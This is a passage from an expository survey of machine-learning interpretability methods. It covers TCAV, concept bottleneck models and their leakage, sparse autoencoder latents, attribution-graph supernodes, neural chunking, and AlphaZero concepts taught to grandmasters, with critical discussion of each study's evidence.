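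Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, using different random pictures for comparison each time. They drop the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a well-known network, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

The test doesn't show whether the direction represents the concept it is named after. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes. A high score for "CEO" might mean only that the network responds to suits.

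To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each one. The word matched the picture more often in some networks' training data than in others'. Testing the networks on pictures without words showed how much each relied on the image, and the TCAV scores closely matched those results. Fifty people also judged two of the networks from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. They correctly identified whether the image or the word mattered more to the network 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The comparison is a little uneven, since nobody was asked to judge the networks from TCAV scores.

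The medical example involved a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, which is a plausible reason why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV only measures a concept's influence and provides no way to make that correction.

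### Building the concepts in

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, changed the model so that people could correct the concepts it uses. The first part of the model, g, maps an image to a score for each named concept. The second part, f, maps those scores to the output, so the prediction is f(g(x)). If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set the bone spur score to zero, and f recalculates the severity of the arthritis.

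Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept values and g learns to predict them. In *sequential* training, developers train g first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores, including its mistakes. In *joint* training, both learn together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to output errors.

The researchers tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade knee arthritis on a four-step scale from 36,369 X-ray observations, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

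| Model | Knee X-rays: root mean square error in the grade | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

These were good results for 2020. Using the concepts did not worsen predictions on the X-rays and lowered accuracy by a few percentage points on the birds. The X-ray concepts were also more accurate than those a linear classifier could read out of the ordinary network (an error of 0.53 instead of 0.68), so a network may only weakly represent a concept that radiologists use unless it is trained to do so.

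Replacing two of the ten X-ray scores with the recorded values cut the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds rose substantially only after the researchers corrected several groups of attributes, partly because the computer chose the groups at random. The independently trained model did best when the researchers replaced every X-ray concept, because its second part had learned from true values. A jointly trained X-ray model whose λ was too small got slightly worse when corrected.

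No radiologist took part in this test, and the X-ray results may overstate how much corrections help. For people who had never shown clear arthritis in either knee, nobody had recorded bone spurs or most of the other concepts, so the dataset's users filled in zeros. Those zeros follow from the grade the model predicts, so entering them as corrections gives it a hint about the answer. A radiologist looking at a new X-ray couldn't provide that hint.

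### Concept lists written by language models

Labelling every training image with every concept takes a lot of expert time, so many newer concept bottleneck models get their concepts from a language model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) prompts a language model for the most important features for recognising each class, then removes phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to the class name, and near-duplicates. Over five runs on a set of 100 everyday categories, this filtering reduced the average number of concepts per class from 26.4 to 17.5. Other methods first find features in a network and then name them.

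A second model, trained on both images and text, can score how well a concept fits an image. This vision-language model turns the image and the phrase naming the concept into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists indicates the fit. This avoids labeling by hand, but it also means that no person has checked the labels. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that language models can hallucinate when they label concepts, and proposes giving unreliable labels less influence in training.

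Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a more basic problem when they replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and, in another test, with terms from Roman law. Models of a common type still correctly classified over 85 percent of the pictures in a set covering 100 everyday categories.

The reason is simple algebra. In these models, each concept score is a weighted sum of the image's features, and the output is a weighted sum of the concept scores. Suppose the image has two features, p and q, and the best predictor of "zebra" is 3p + q. If the concepts are "striped" = p + q and "hoofed" = p − q, the model can compute

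3p + q = 2 × striped + 1 × hoofed

If someone replaces them with "jurisprudence" = 2p + q and "fifth" = q, the model can compute

3p + q = 1.5 × jurisprudence − 0.5 × fifth

The output is identical for every picture. With enough different concepts, the second set of weights can undo whatever the first set did, regardless of what the concepts are called. A reader of the first equation would still believe that stripes count twice as much as hooves.

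Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step, which turns negative numbers into zero, so that the two sets of weights no longer merge into one. In their abstract, they place this step between the concept scores and the classifier, but in their method section they place it inside the calculation of the scores. In the second arrangement, the last set of weights before the scores can still merge with the classifier's, so the step may be less effective than it sounds. They also suggest swapping in an irrelevant list of concepts to see whether accuracy falls, which is a sound test in either arrangement. They note that concept bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than a plain classifier built on the same image features.

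*CBX-Bench* (2026) describes how researchers have begun to evaluate such concepts for quality, visual grounding and faithfulness. It adds a panel of AI models and checks their ratings against human preferences. In the zebra example, people could prefer "striped" to "jurisprudence" even though the model works equally well with either.

### What a score of 0.7 can carry

A concept score can also contain information that its name doesn't convey, which researchers call leakage. For example, a network trained only to detect bone spurs might learn to count a narrow joint space as evidence, because spurs are more common in knees that have one. It might then give a knee with a spur 0.7 if the joint space is normal and 0.9 if it is narrow.

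Suppose the first part of a model gives two knees scores of 0.7 and 0.9 for the concept "spur". A reader would take both scores to mean that the knee has a spur. The second part of the model can use the difference between them as a measure of joint space, and predict grade 1 for the first knee and grade 2 for the second with the formula 5 × score − 2.5. If a radiologist looks at the first knee, agrees that there is a spur, and enters a score of 1, the predicted grade rises from 1 to 2.5, although she has only confirmed that the spur is there.

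*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) warned of leakage, using the same knee and bird datasets. It suggested that the cause was joint training, which rewards any concept score that helps with the final answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The true concept values were always "no", so without leakage the second network should have been right half the time. It was right 69 percent of the time, because a digit's score for "four" depends on how much it resembles a four, and so contains some information about which digit it is.

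The second experiment left out a concept that the task required. Three independent quantities could each be positive or negative, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. Performance is the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. Given the true values of the two named concepts, the answer is uncertain only when exactly one of them is positive. These cases make up half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of all "yes"–"no" pairs are ties, and the best possible result is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third quantity in the exact scores of the two named concepts.

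### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The CUB bird photographs are still the standard test for concept bottlenecks. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how well the species can be identified from the attributes that annotators recorded for each photograph. Their best classifier was 37.5 percent accurate, while common concept models exceed 70 percent. The recorded attributes are noisy and leave out shades that a camera captures, so 37.5 percent isn't a strict upper limit, but the gap still needs explaining.

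Some of the extra accuracy comes from information that is not in the concept scores a reader sees. In a concept embedding model, a popular variant, each concept has a list of numbers behind its visible score, and the second part of the model receives these lists. One such model identified species with 76.9 percent accuracy, compared with 69.7 percent for a classifier that received only the visible scores. The gap was wider when concept labels were made separately for each photograph, at 67.5 percent compared with 52.2 percent.

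More of the extra accuracy comes from information in the concept scores. The researchers trained networks in which each concept score depended on one small patch of the image, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores alone.

| Area that can affect a concept score | Concepts correct | Species recovered from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
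| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Going from the whole image to the largest patch lowers concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points. Much of the species information in the full-image scores therefore has little to do with detecting the named attribute. The researchers acknowledge that changing the network may have had other effects too.

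Even a small patch can be on the wrong part of the bird. For concepts about the head, the patch with the highest score was near the head in 80 percent of cases. For concepts about the body, it was near the right part in only 18 percent, because the network mostly used the head for those too. The training labels contribute to this, because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes. A network that recognises a crow by its head can therefore predict the attributes of its tail correctly. Training on labels for each photograph changed the figures to 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body, but the figures for tails and legs remained below 10 percent.

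Finally, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, about twice as much as when they blurred a random area. The predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases, so a user would sometimes have seen a different answer with almost the same reasons.

### Attempts to stop the leaks

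One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the second part receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with concepts that carried no information about the answer. Exact scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding reduced it to about 0.5, as expected for uninformative concepts. In the knee example, rounding would turn both 0.7 and 0.9 into "yes".

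Restricting concepts to yes-or-no answers instead of fractions works less well when the list is long. Eight such answers have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own, and the bird task has 112 concepts. A network that recognises the species from the bird's head can still pass on the species by setting all 112 to that species' usual values. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images.

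Researchers also tried adding unlabelled concepts to absorb whatever the named ones left out, but the extra concept didn't reliably capture the missing quantity and sometimes duplicated the named ones. Removing correlations between concepts failed too, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other. Training the two parts of the model independently on rounded concepts is stricter, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that it lowers accuracy.

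Progress is also hard to measure. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy beyond what the best predictor could achieve from the true concepts. This definition would miss a model that detects concepts badly and makes up for it by leaking, as long as its accuracy stays under that limit. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead estimates how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. The lowest score among its four models was 0.0017, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. But the model with that score predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, which is partly why its concepts leak so little.

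### When a needed concept is missing

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. With 22 of the bird concepts, a model with little leakage identified 47.6 percent of species. One with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3 percent and detected the named concepts about equally well.

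The second part of such a model may ignore the named concepts, in which case correcting them has no effect. To prevent this, he adds a penalty during training for every wrong answer the model gives when all the named concepts have their true values. With the penalty, models that had barely responded to corrections improved when the concepts were corrected. He also compared which inputs had the largest weights for each species. With the penalty, an average of 4.3 of the top five were the same as in the model with little leakage, compared with 2.0 without it. When he trained the model with little leakage twice, the two versions shared an average of 4.5.

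This is a good reason to allow some leakage, but it doesn't establish what the reader should believe. The top five weights leave out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed numbers, which must be large if they account for most of a 26-point gain. He also trained a network with the penalty but without teaching it to predict the concepts. This network responded well to corrections, although its scores matched the concepts much less closely than a concept bottleneck's do. A model can therefore benefit from a correction even if the original score was a poor measure of the concept.

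Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse the fidelity of an explanation with the accuracy of the model. If the output depends only on 22 true-or-false concepts, listing them accounts for everything the second part of the model used, even when the answer is wrong. A leaky model is right more often, but the same list accounts for less of what it used.

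A designer can use the leaky model and tell users that it leaks. In this example the second part is a weighted sum, so the computer can show the total contribution of the unnamed numbers on one line, like the hospital screen's line for "all other codes". A radiologist who saw "bone spur 0.4, joint space 0.3, unnamed image features 1.6" would know that correcting the value for the spur won't change the model's output much.

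### When annotators disagree

All of these methods assume that somebody knows the true value of each concept. Each bird photograph had labels from one online worker who wasn't a bird expert. Some workers called a species' belly red and others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled such differences by majority vote. If more than half of the photographs of crows had the label "black wings", all crows got it. The vote removes mistakes, but it also removes real variation. If a species has red males and brown females, both get the colour of whichever sex appears in more photographs.

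Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match the labels for individual photographs in about 82 percent of cases. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because most attributes are absent from most birds. It rises only to 84 percent among labels that the workers said they were sure of, so doubt isn't the main cause of the mismatches. Often the attribute is typical of the species but hidden in the photograph. A model that scores 95 percent against the voted labels must therefore sometimes predict attributes that aren't visible, such as the colour of hidden legs.

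Two radiologists read the X-rays for the overall grade and the joint space, with a procedure for settling some of their disagreements. Only one radiologist read each of the other eight concepts, including bone spurs. The data therefore can't show how often a second radiologist would have disagreed about a spur, or whether a "correction" to the model's score was only a difference of opinion.

Even if nothing leaks, a score of 0.7 for "bone spur" could mean several things. The spur could be small, the image could be blurred, or radiologists could disagree about what counts as a spur. If the hospital had three radiologists label each training image and kept all three answers, it could train the model so that the score predicts the share of radiologists who would say yes. The screen could then show "about 7 in 10 radiologists would call this a spur", and the hospital could check that by asking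 ten of them.

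## Units found inside a neural network

A concept bottleneck starts from a list of concepts that someone has written down. Researchers can also start from a trained network, search its activations by computer for recurring parts, and then ask what each part means. A listed concept such as "bone spur" has a familiar name but may not match anything in the network. Parts found by the search do describe the activations, so the reader's problem is instead to understand what they mean when they may have no familiar name.

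Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text.

### Rewriting activations as a short sum

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few parts from a long list. Researchers hope that each part, unlike a single neuron, has one meaning.

Suppose a layer produces a list x of 768 activations for each token. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns x into m numbers, f₁ to f_m. None is negative and most are zero. The second half, the decoder, uses them to rebuild x:

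x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of 768 numbers that the autoencoder learns in training, and b is a constant. One entry in the list, with its direction, is a latent. (Researchers often call latents "features", but they aren't raw features in the sense of inputs.) The full set is the dictionary. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. S grows with the number or size of the active latents, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions add a third term to reactivate unused latents.

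Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. The smallest had about 35 active latents per token and the largest about 44, while the largest had less than half the reconstruction error. Describing what the layer held for one token would take a list of about 40 latents.

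The autoencoder is trained without labels, so researchers label its latents afterwards. They read the texts on which a latent is active, or give them to another language model, and write down what the texts have in common. A label made this way doesn't show whether the latent is also active on other texts that fit the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines this property, called sensitivity. If a "chemistry" latent is inactive on half of all chemistry texts, a reader who doesn't see "chemistry" in an explanation may wrongly conclude that chemistry played no part.

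### Bigger dictionaries, different units

The units also depend on the size of the dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text, an effect called feature splitting. Larger dictionaries can also contain latents for things the smaller ones don't represent, such as particular chemical elements.

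Splitting only replaces a broad category with narrower ones, as when a birdwatcher says "robin" instead of "bird", but the sparsity penalty can also push the autoencoder to merge things that were separate. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, would be enough. A blue square then activates two latents, "blue" and "square", so with a penalty of 0.1 per active latent, the total is 0.2. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, describes the same blue square with one active latent and a penalty of 0.1. The larger dictionary has a lower loss, although it contains no latent for "blue".

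Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, the researchers added latents to it from a larger one. If the error falls, the added latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. To sort latents quickly, the researchers treated one as new if its direction wasn't close to any direction in the smaller dictionary. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary were new, including one for the phrase "make sure". The count depends on a cut-off that they chose after exploring the data, but adding new latents reduced the error on average, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

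One test of whether directions are atomic used a second autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each direction from about four of them.

| Latent in the large dictionary | Some of the parts it breaks into |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
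| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so the test wasn't hard.

These results are good evidence that latents can be broken into smaller parts, but they don't establish that those parts are the smallest. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, and changing its dictionary size or its limit on active entries could split or merge the parts it found. Even if the "Einstein" direction is roughly a sum of "scientist" and "German", later layers may respond to Einstein as a whole.

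For a reader, "Einstein" is a better unit than "scientist, German, famous, starts with E", because the name brings all of those attributes to mind at once, while the reader has to work out whom the list describes.

A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines. It cites work from 2025 whose title reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which would be evidence against a unique set of features even at a fixed autoencoder size. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) keeps the idea of an atomic unit as a standard for evaluating latents, and reports that latents have hidden multiple meanings and overlap with one another.

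Leask and colleagues aren't sure that canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task, though they studied only two models and no very large autoencoders. This is sensible advice for a researcher, but two explanations of the same model can then list different units simply because their designers chose different dictionary sizes. An explanation built from latents should therefore state its dictionary size.

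### From latents to supernodes

A list of latents for one layer doesn't show how the model reached its answer. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, presents a method for finding this out. The method uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a calculation inside the network instead of rebuilding its activations. The researchers replace the imitated blocks with transcoders and call the result a replacement model.

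For a given prompt, the open-source program *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of each active latent on the other latents and on the scores for the next token. It also calculates the effects of the input tokens and of "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. These effects form an attribution graph, with latents as points and effects as the lines between them. The graph describes the replacement model, so its fidelity to the original model depends on how much ends up in the error nodes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took.

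A graph can have hundreds of points even after the program removes the weakest ones, so researchers merge latents with related meanings and roles into supernodes. The usual example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model completes with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses it to show reasoning in two steps, from Dallas to Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, and from Texas to Austin.

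*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) shows a graph for this prompt from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The graph has 42 latents after heavy pruning. In a simplified version, suppose that some latents respond to Texan cities, others to Texan politics, and others to the word "Texas". The researcher groups them into a supernode called "Texas". She groups latents that mainly raise the score of "Austin" as the next word into another, called "say Austin". With two more supernodes, "Dallas" and "capital", she has a one-sentence explanation: "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "say Austin".

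Researchers test this hypothesis by changing the values of the latents in a supernode and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Patel and colleagues did this with 100 questions about capitals. Setting the latents for the intermediate place to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, even on questions the model had got wrong.

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the group affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the members belong together. If one latent in "Texas" produces the whole effect and the other nine have none, or if two have opposite effects, the group can still pass the test. The nurse's line "heart failure 8" had the same weakness. Changing one member at a time would reveal this, and changing random groups of the same size would show how much of the effect comes merely from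 disturbing the network.

Before any test, the researcher decides how heavily to prune the graph, which latents to ignore, such as those for punctuation, and how broad each group should be. The right breadth depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, latents for Louisiana and Arkansas could share a supernode for neighbouring states, but in a question about New Orleans, Louisiana would need its own. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts these graphs, describes its users as building a smaller graph from their hypotheses about the model. A researcher who expects two steps may well draw supernodes for those two and never look for a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

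### Letting a computer form the groups

Grouping by hand also takes one to two hours per graph, according to Patel and colleagues. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes printing out the activations for the Dallas graph and annotating them over several days.

Patel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group latents. The model first describes each latent, based on five texts that activate the latent and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It is then given the prompt and the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents, and it forms and names groups. It adds the remaining latents in batches of 50, then merges duplicates and drops irrelevant groups. A small graph costs about five cents to process and a large one about sixty.

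They compared the result with human groupings of 15 graphs, using two tests that a language model also carried out. In the first, the model received a description of a supernode and ten descriptions of latents, and had to pick the one latent that belonged to the supernode. In the second, it received ten texts and had to pick the five that activated a latent in the supernode.

| Grouping | Correct latent found | Correct texts found | Latents per group |
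|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| By GPT-5 mini, top 50 latents | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| By GPT-5 mini, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| At random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The first test favours the automatic method, because GPT-5 mini forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. People may have grouped latents by their role in the graph, which a description doesn't always show. The wrong options also came from latents left outside every group. Once GPT-5 mini has grouped all the relevant latents, mostly irrelevant ones remain, which probably makes the right option easier to spot. People and GPT-5 mini did about equally well on the second test, which uses texts.

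The results on questions about capitals are more convincing. GPT-5 mini formed a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 graphs. It missed the relevant latents in two others, and the last graph had none. But the researchers knew what the right group was. They also searched the graphs of 1,000 Wikipedia snippets for something new. A language model chose ten for them to inspect, and they found two interesting. In one, the prompt ended "the highway begins to follow the North", the model continued with "Fork", and latents for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure known from earlier research.

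ADAG, a method by Arora and colleagues, groups neurons by their attribution profiles, which reflect their place in the calculation. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), run a set of related prompts and group latents that respond to them in similar ways. Grouping by meaning, as probe prompting does, is the natural choice for someone who wants to read the graph. For someone who wants to change the model's behaviour, grouping by attribution profile seems safer, since two latents with the same label can have different effects.

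### Recurring patterns called chunks

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues instead look for patterns across many neurons at once, and borrow the word "chunk" for them. They proposed this approach in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) and extended it in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025). They propose that a well-trained network's activity mirrors the regularities in its training data, which they call the reflection hypothesis. If so, people should be able to make sense of that activity by noticing recurring patterns in it, as they do with what they see and hear.

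Here, a chunk is a region around the average activity of a subset of a network's neurons. A made-up network with three neurons illustrates how to find the chunk for the word "cheese".

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "cheese" | 0.9 | −0.4 | −2.1 |
| Second "cheese" | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Third "cheese" | 1.1 | 1.4 | −1.9 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, the method drops neuron 2 because its activation varies too much from its average. The centre of the chunk is 1.0 for neuron 1 and −2.0 for neuron 3. The largest squared distance from this centre among the three examples is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which becomes the limit. The papers also divide each distance by the number of neurons, which doesn't affect the comparison. A new token with activations of 1.05 and −2.05 has a squared distance of 0.005, so the method counts it as "cheese". A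 token with activations of 0.7 and −2.0 has a squared distance of 0.09, which is over the limit.

This procedure, called population averaging, selects neurons that are stable for a word, even if they are not specific to it. For example, Neuron 3 might be at −2.0 for every word in the language. Wu and colleagues partly deal with this by trying forty tolerances and keeping the one that best balances hits against false alarms on the training data.

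Another method, discrete sequence chunking, is for small networks. It sorts each neuron's activity into a few levels, writes the network's state as a string of symbols, and repeatedly merges strings that often follow each other. For large networks without labels, unsupervised chunk discovery learns a dictionary in which each token's activity should be close to one entry. It represents the whole state by the single closest entry, whereas a sparse autoencoder can combine entries to describe a token as "blue" plus "square".

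The first experiments used small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one letter at a time and carry a memory state forward. The researchers trained them on sequences in which ABCD kept appearing. A lookup table recovered the input letters perfectly from the strings of symbols on new data. When the researchers replaced a network's state with one recorded at another letter, which they call grafting, the network's prediction changed accordingly.

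Grafting also helped a network predict the new word ABCDLMN after it had learned ABCD and JKLMN separately, but the experimenters had supplied part of the solution. After each D, they inserted the state that makes the network predict L, the correct next letter.

In LLaMA-3, a language model with eight billion parameters, population averaging found patterns for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" that detected each word in new text with few false alarms. Grafting the pattern for one of these words made the model write about that food. Setting the same neurons to zero could make it avoid the word even when the prompt called for it. The longer paper also tested the hundred most frequent English words in several types of network, and looked for a pattern that marks stories in which someone goes to a place with food, buys something, eats it and reacts.

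Wu and colleagues report that their patterns detected the words better than the most relevant latents of a sparse autoencoder did. But population averaging used word labels to choose the neurons, while the autoencoder learned its latents without labels. A classifier trained on the same labelled examples would have been a fairer comparison.

### A chunk for the network or for the reader

The analogy with human perception fails when a person tries to read the pattern. Unlike "FBI", a region in the activity of thousands of neurons is something the network has learned and the reader hasn't, and nobody can read it directly. It becomes one item for the reader only when someone labels it "cheese", and she is then using a word she already knew.

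In the unsupervised version, the patterns have no words attached to them. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2,000 patterns for each layer of LLaMA-3 on sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma* and compared the patterns with parts of speech. Some patterns appeared for commas and some for adjectives, at least in the early layers. A reader would have to learn to recognise "pattern 1,204" from examples, which she could do if it came up often and always in similar places.

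Labeling a pattern with a word can also overstate what the pattern contains. Averaging over many occurrences of "cheese" removes whatever the network represents about any particular cheese. Wu and colleagues warn that averaging may work less well if the network uses different patterns for one word in different contexts. That may be common, because their small networks developed extra patterns in training, apparently to distinguish letters that meant different things in different words.

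A pattern that recurs is a candidate for a unit of explanation, and grafting shows that the network uses it. Wu and colleagues tested networks, not people, so their experiments don't show whether such patterns help a reader. Researchers could settle this with a simulation task in which they show readers which patterns are active and ask them to predict the next word.

### Chess concepts without names

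Chess is a rare case where people learned units found inside a network. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human chess players don't have.

AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play it preferred and lines it had rejected, and recorded the activations at each step. They then searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

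v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines. (A v of all zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so in practice the preferred line presumably has to win by some margin.) The idea is that AlphaZero chose the line because it contains more of some concept, and v points towards that concept.

Most of these directions were useless for teaching. Schut and colleagues first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn a concept from example positions and then find the right moves in new ones. This test removed 97.6 percent of the directions. They then tested whether positions from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than positions from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest and left fewer than one in fifty of the original directions.

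Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, then solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of puzzles in brackets are consistent with the percentages in the paper.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
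|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though the last did so by a single puzzle.

The study had no control group, so the cause of the grandmasters' gain is uncertain. The researchers had also trained the weaker network on random positions, and it improved much less than with the concept's own examples, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. The grandmasters may have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero's answer is often the move a strong player would dismiss. The second set of puzzles could also have been easier.

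The players' comments suggest that they learned at least some specific ideas. In one puzzle, White can move a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero instead attacks with the bishop first, which provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king, and then retreats it to that square. The grandmaster chose the natural move but called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the analysis. This player solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept, then two of four new ones. Another player found AlphaZero's move in a first-phase puzzle about valuing space over material, but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept.

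The grandmasters received no name or definition for any concept, only a few positions and the moves that followed. These examples were prototypes in the sense used for past patients. It probably helped that the grandmasters already knew many chess patterns to compare them with, and a beginner might have learned nothing from four puzzles. Without a name, though, it's hard for one grandmaster to tell another which of AlphaZero's ideas applies to a position. The nurse has the opposite problem with "transition burden", a name for a pattern she hasn't learned to see.

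### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin words for machine concepts, because people and machines divide up the world differently and familiar words hide the difference. For example, in 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the sentiment neuron. A new word, such as "sentiment-M", would remind readers that the machine's concept of sentiment may differ from theirs.

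One objection to coining a new word is that a longer description in ordinary English would do. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people could in principle manage without the word "house", but they would have to repeat the description every time and couldn't form "houseboat". As with "transition burden", this reply supports a new word only if the reader will meet the word often.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers train only the new word's embedding, using examples of answers that do and don't fit the concept it stands for. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves as before when the word isn't used.

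Two of the first three tests taught the model a human concept. Gemma, a language model from Google, never met the researchers' length requirements for long answers until the prompt contained a new word for "ensure", and then it met them much more often. In the other test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so a hundred guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69 percent chance. A new word for "diverse" raised Gemma's chances considerably.

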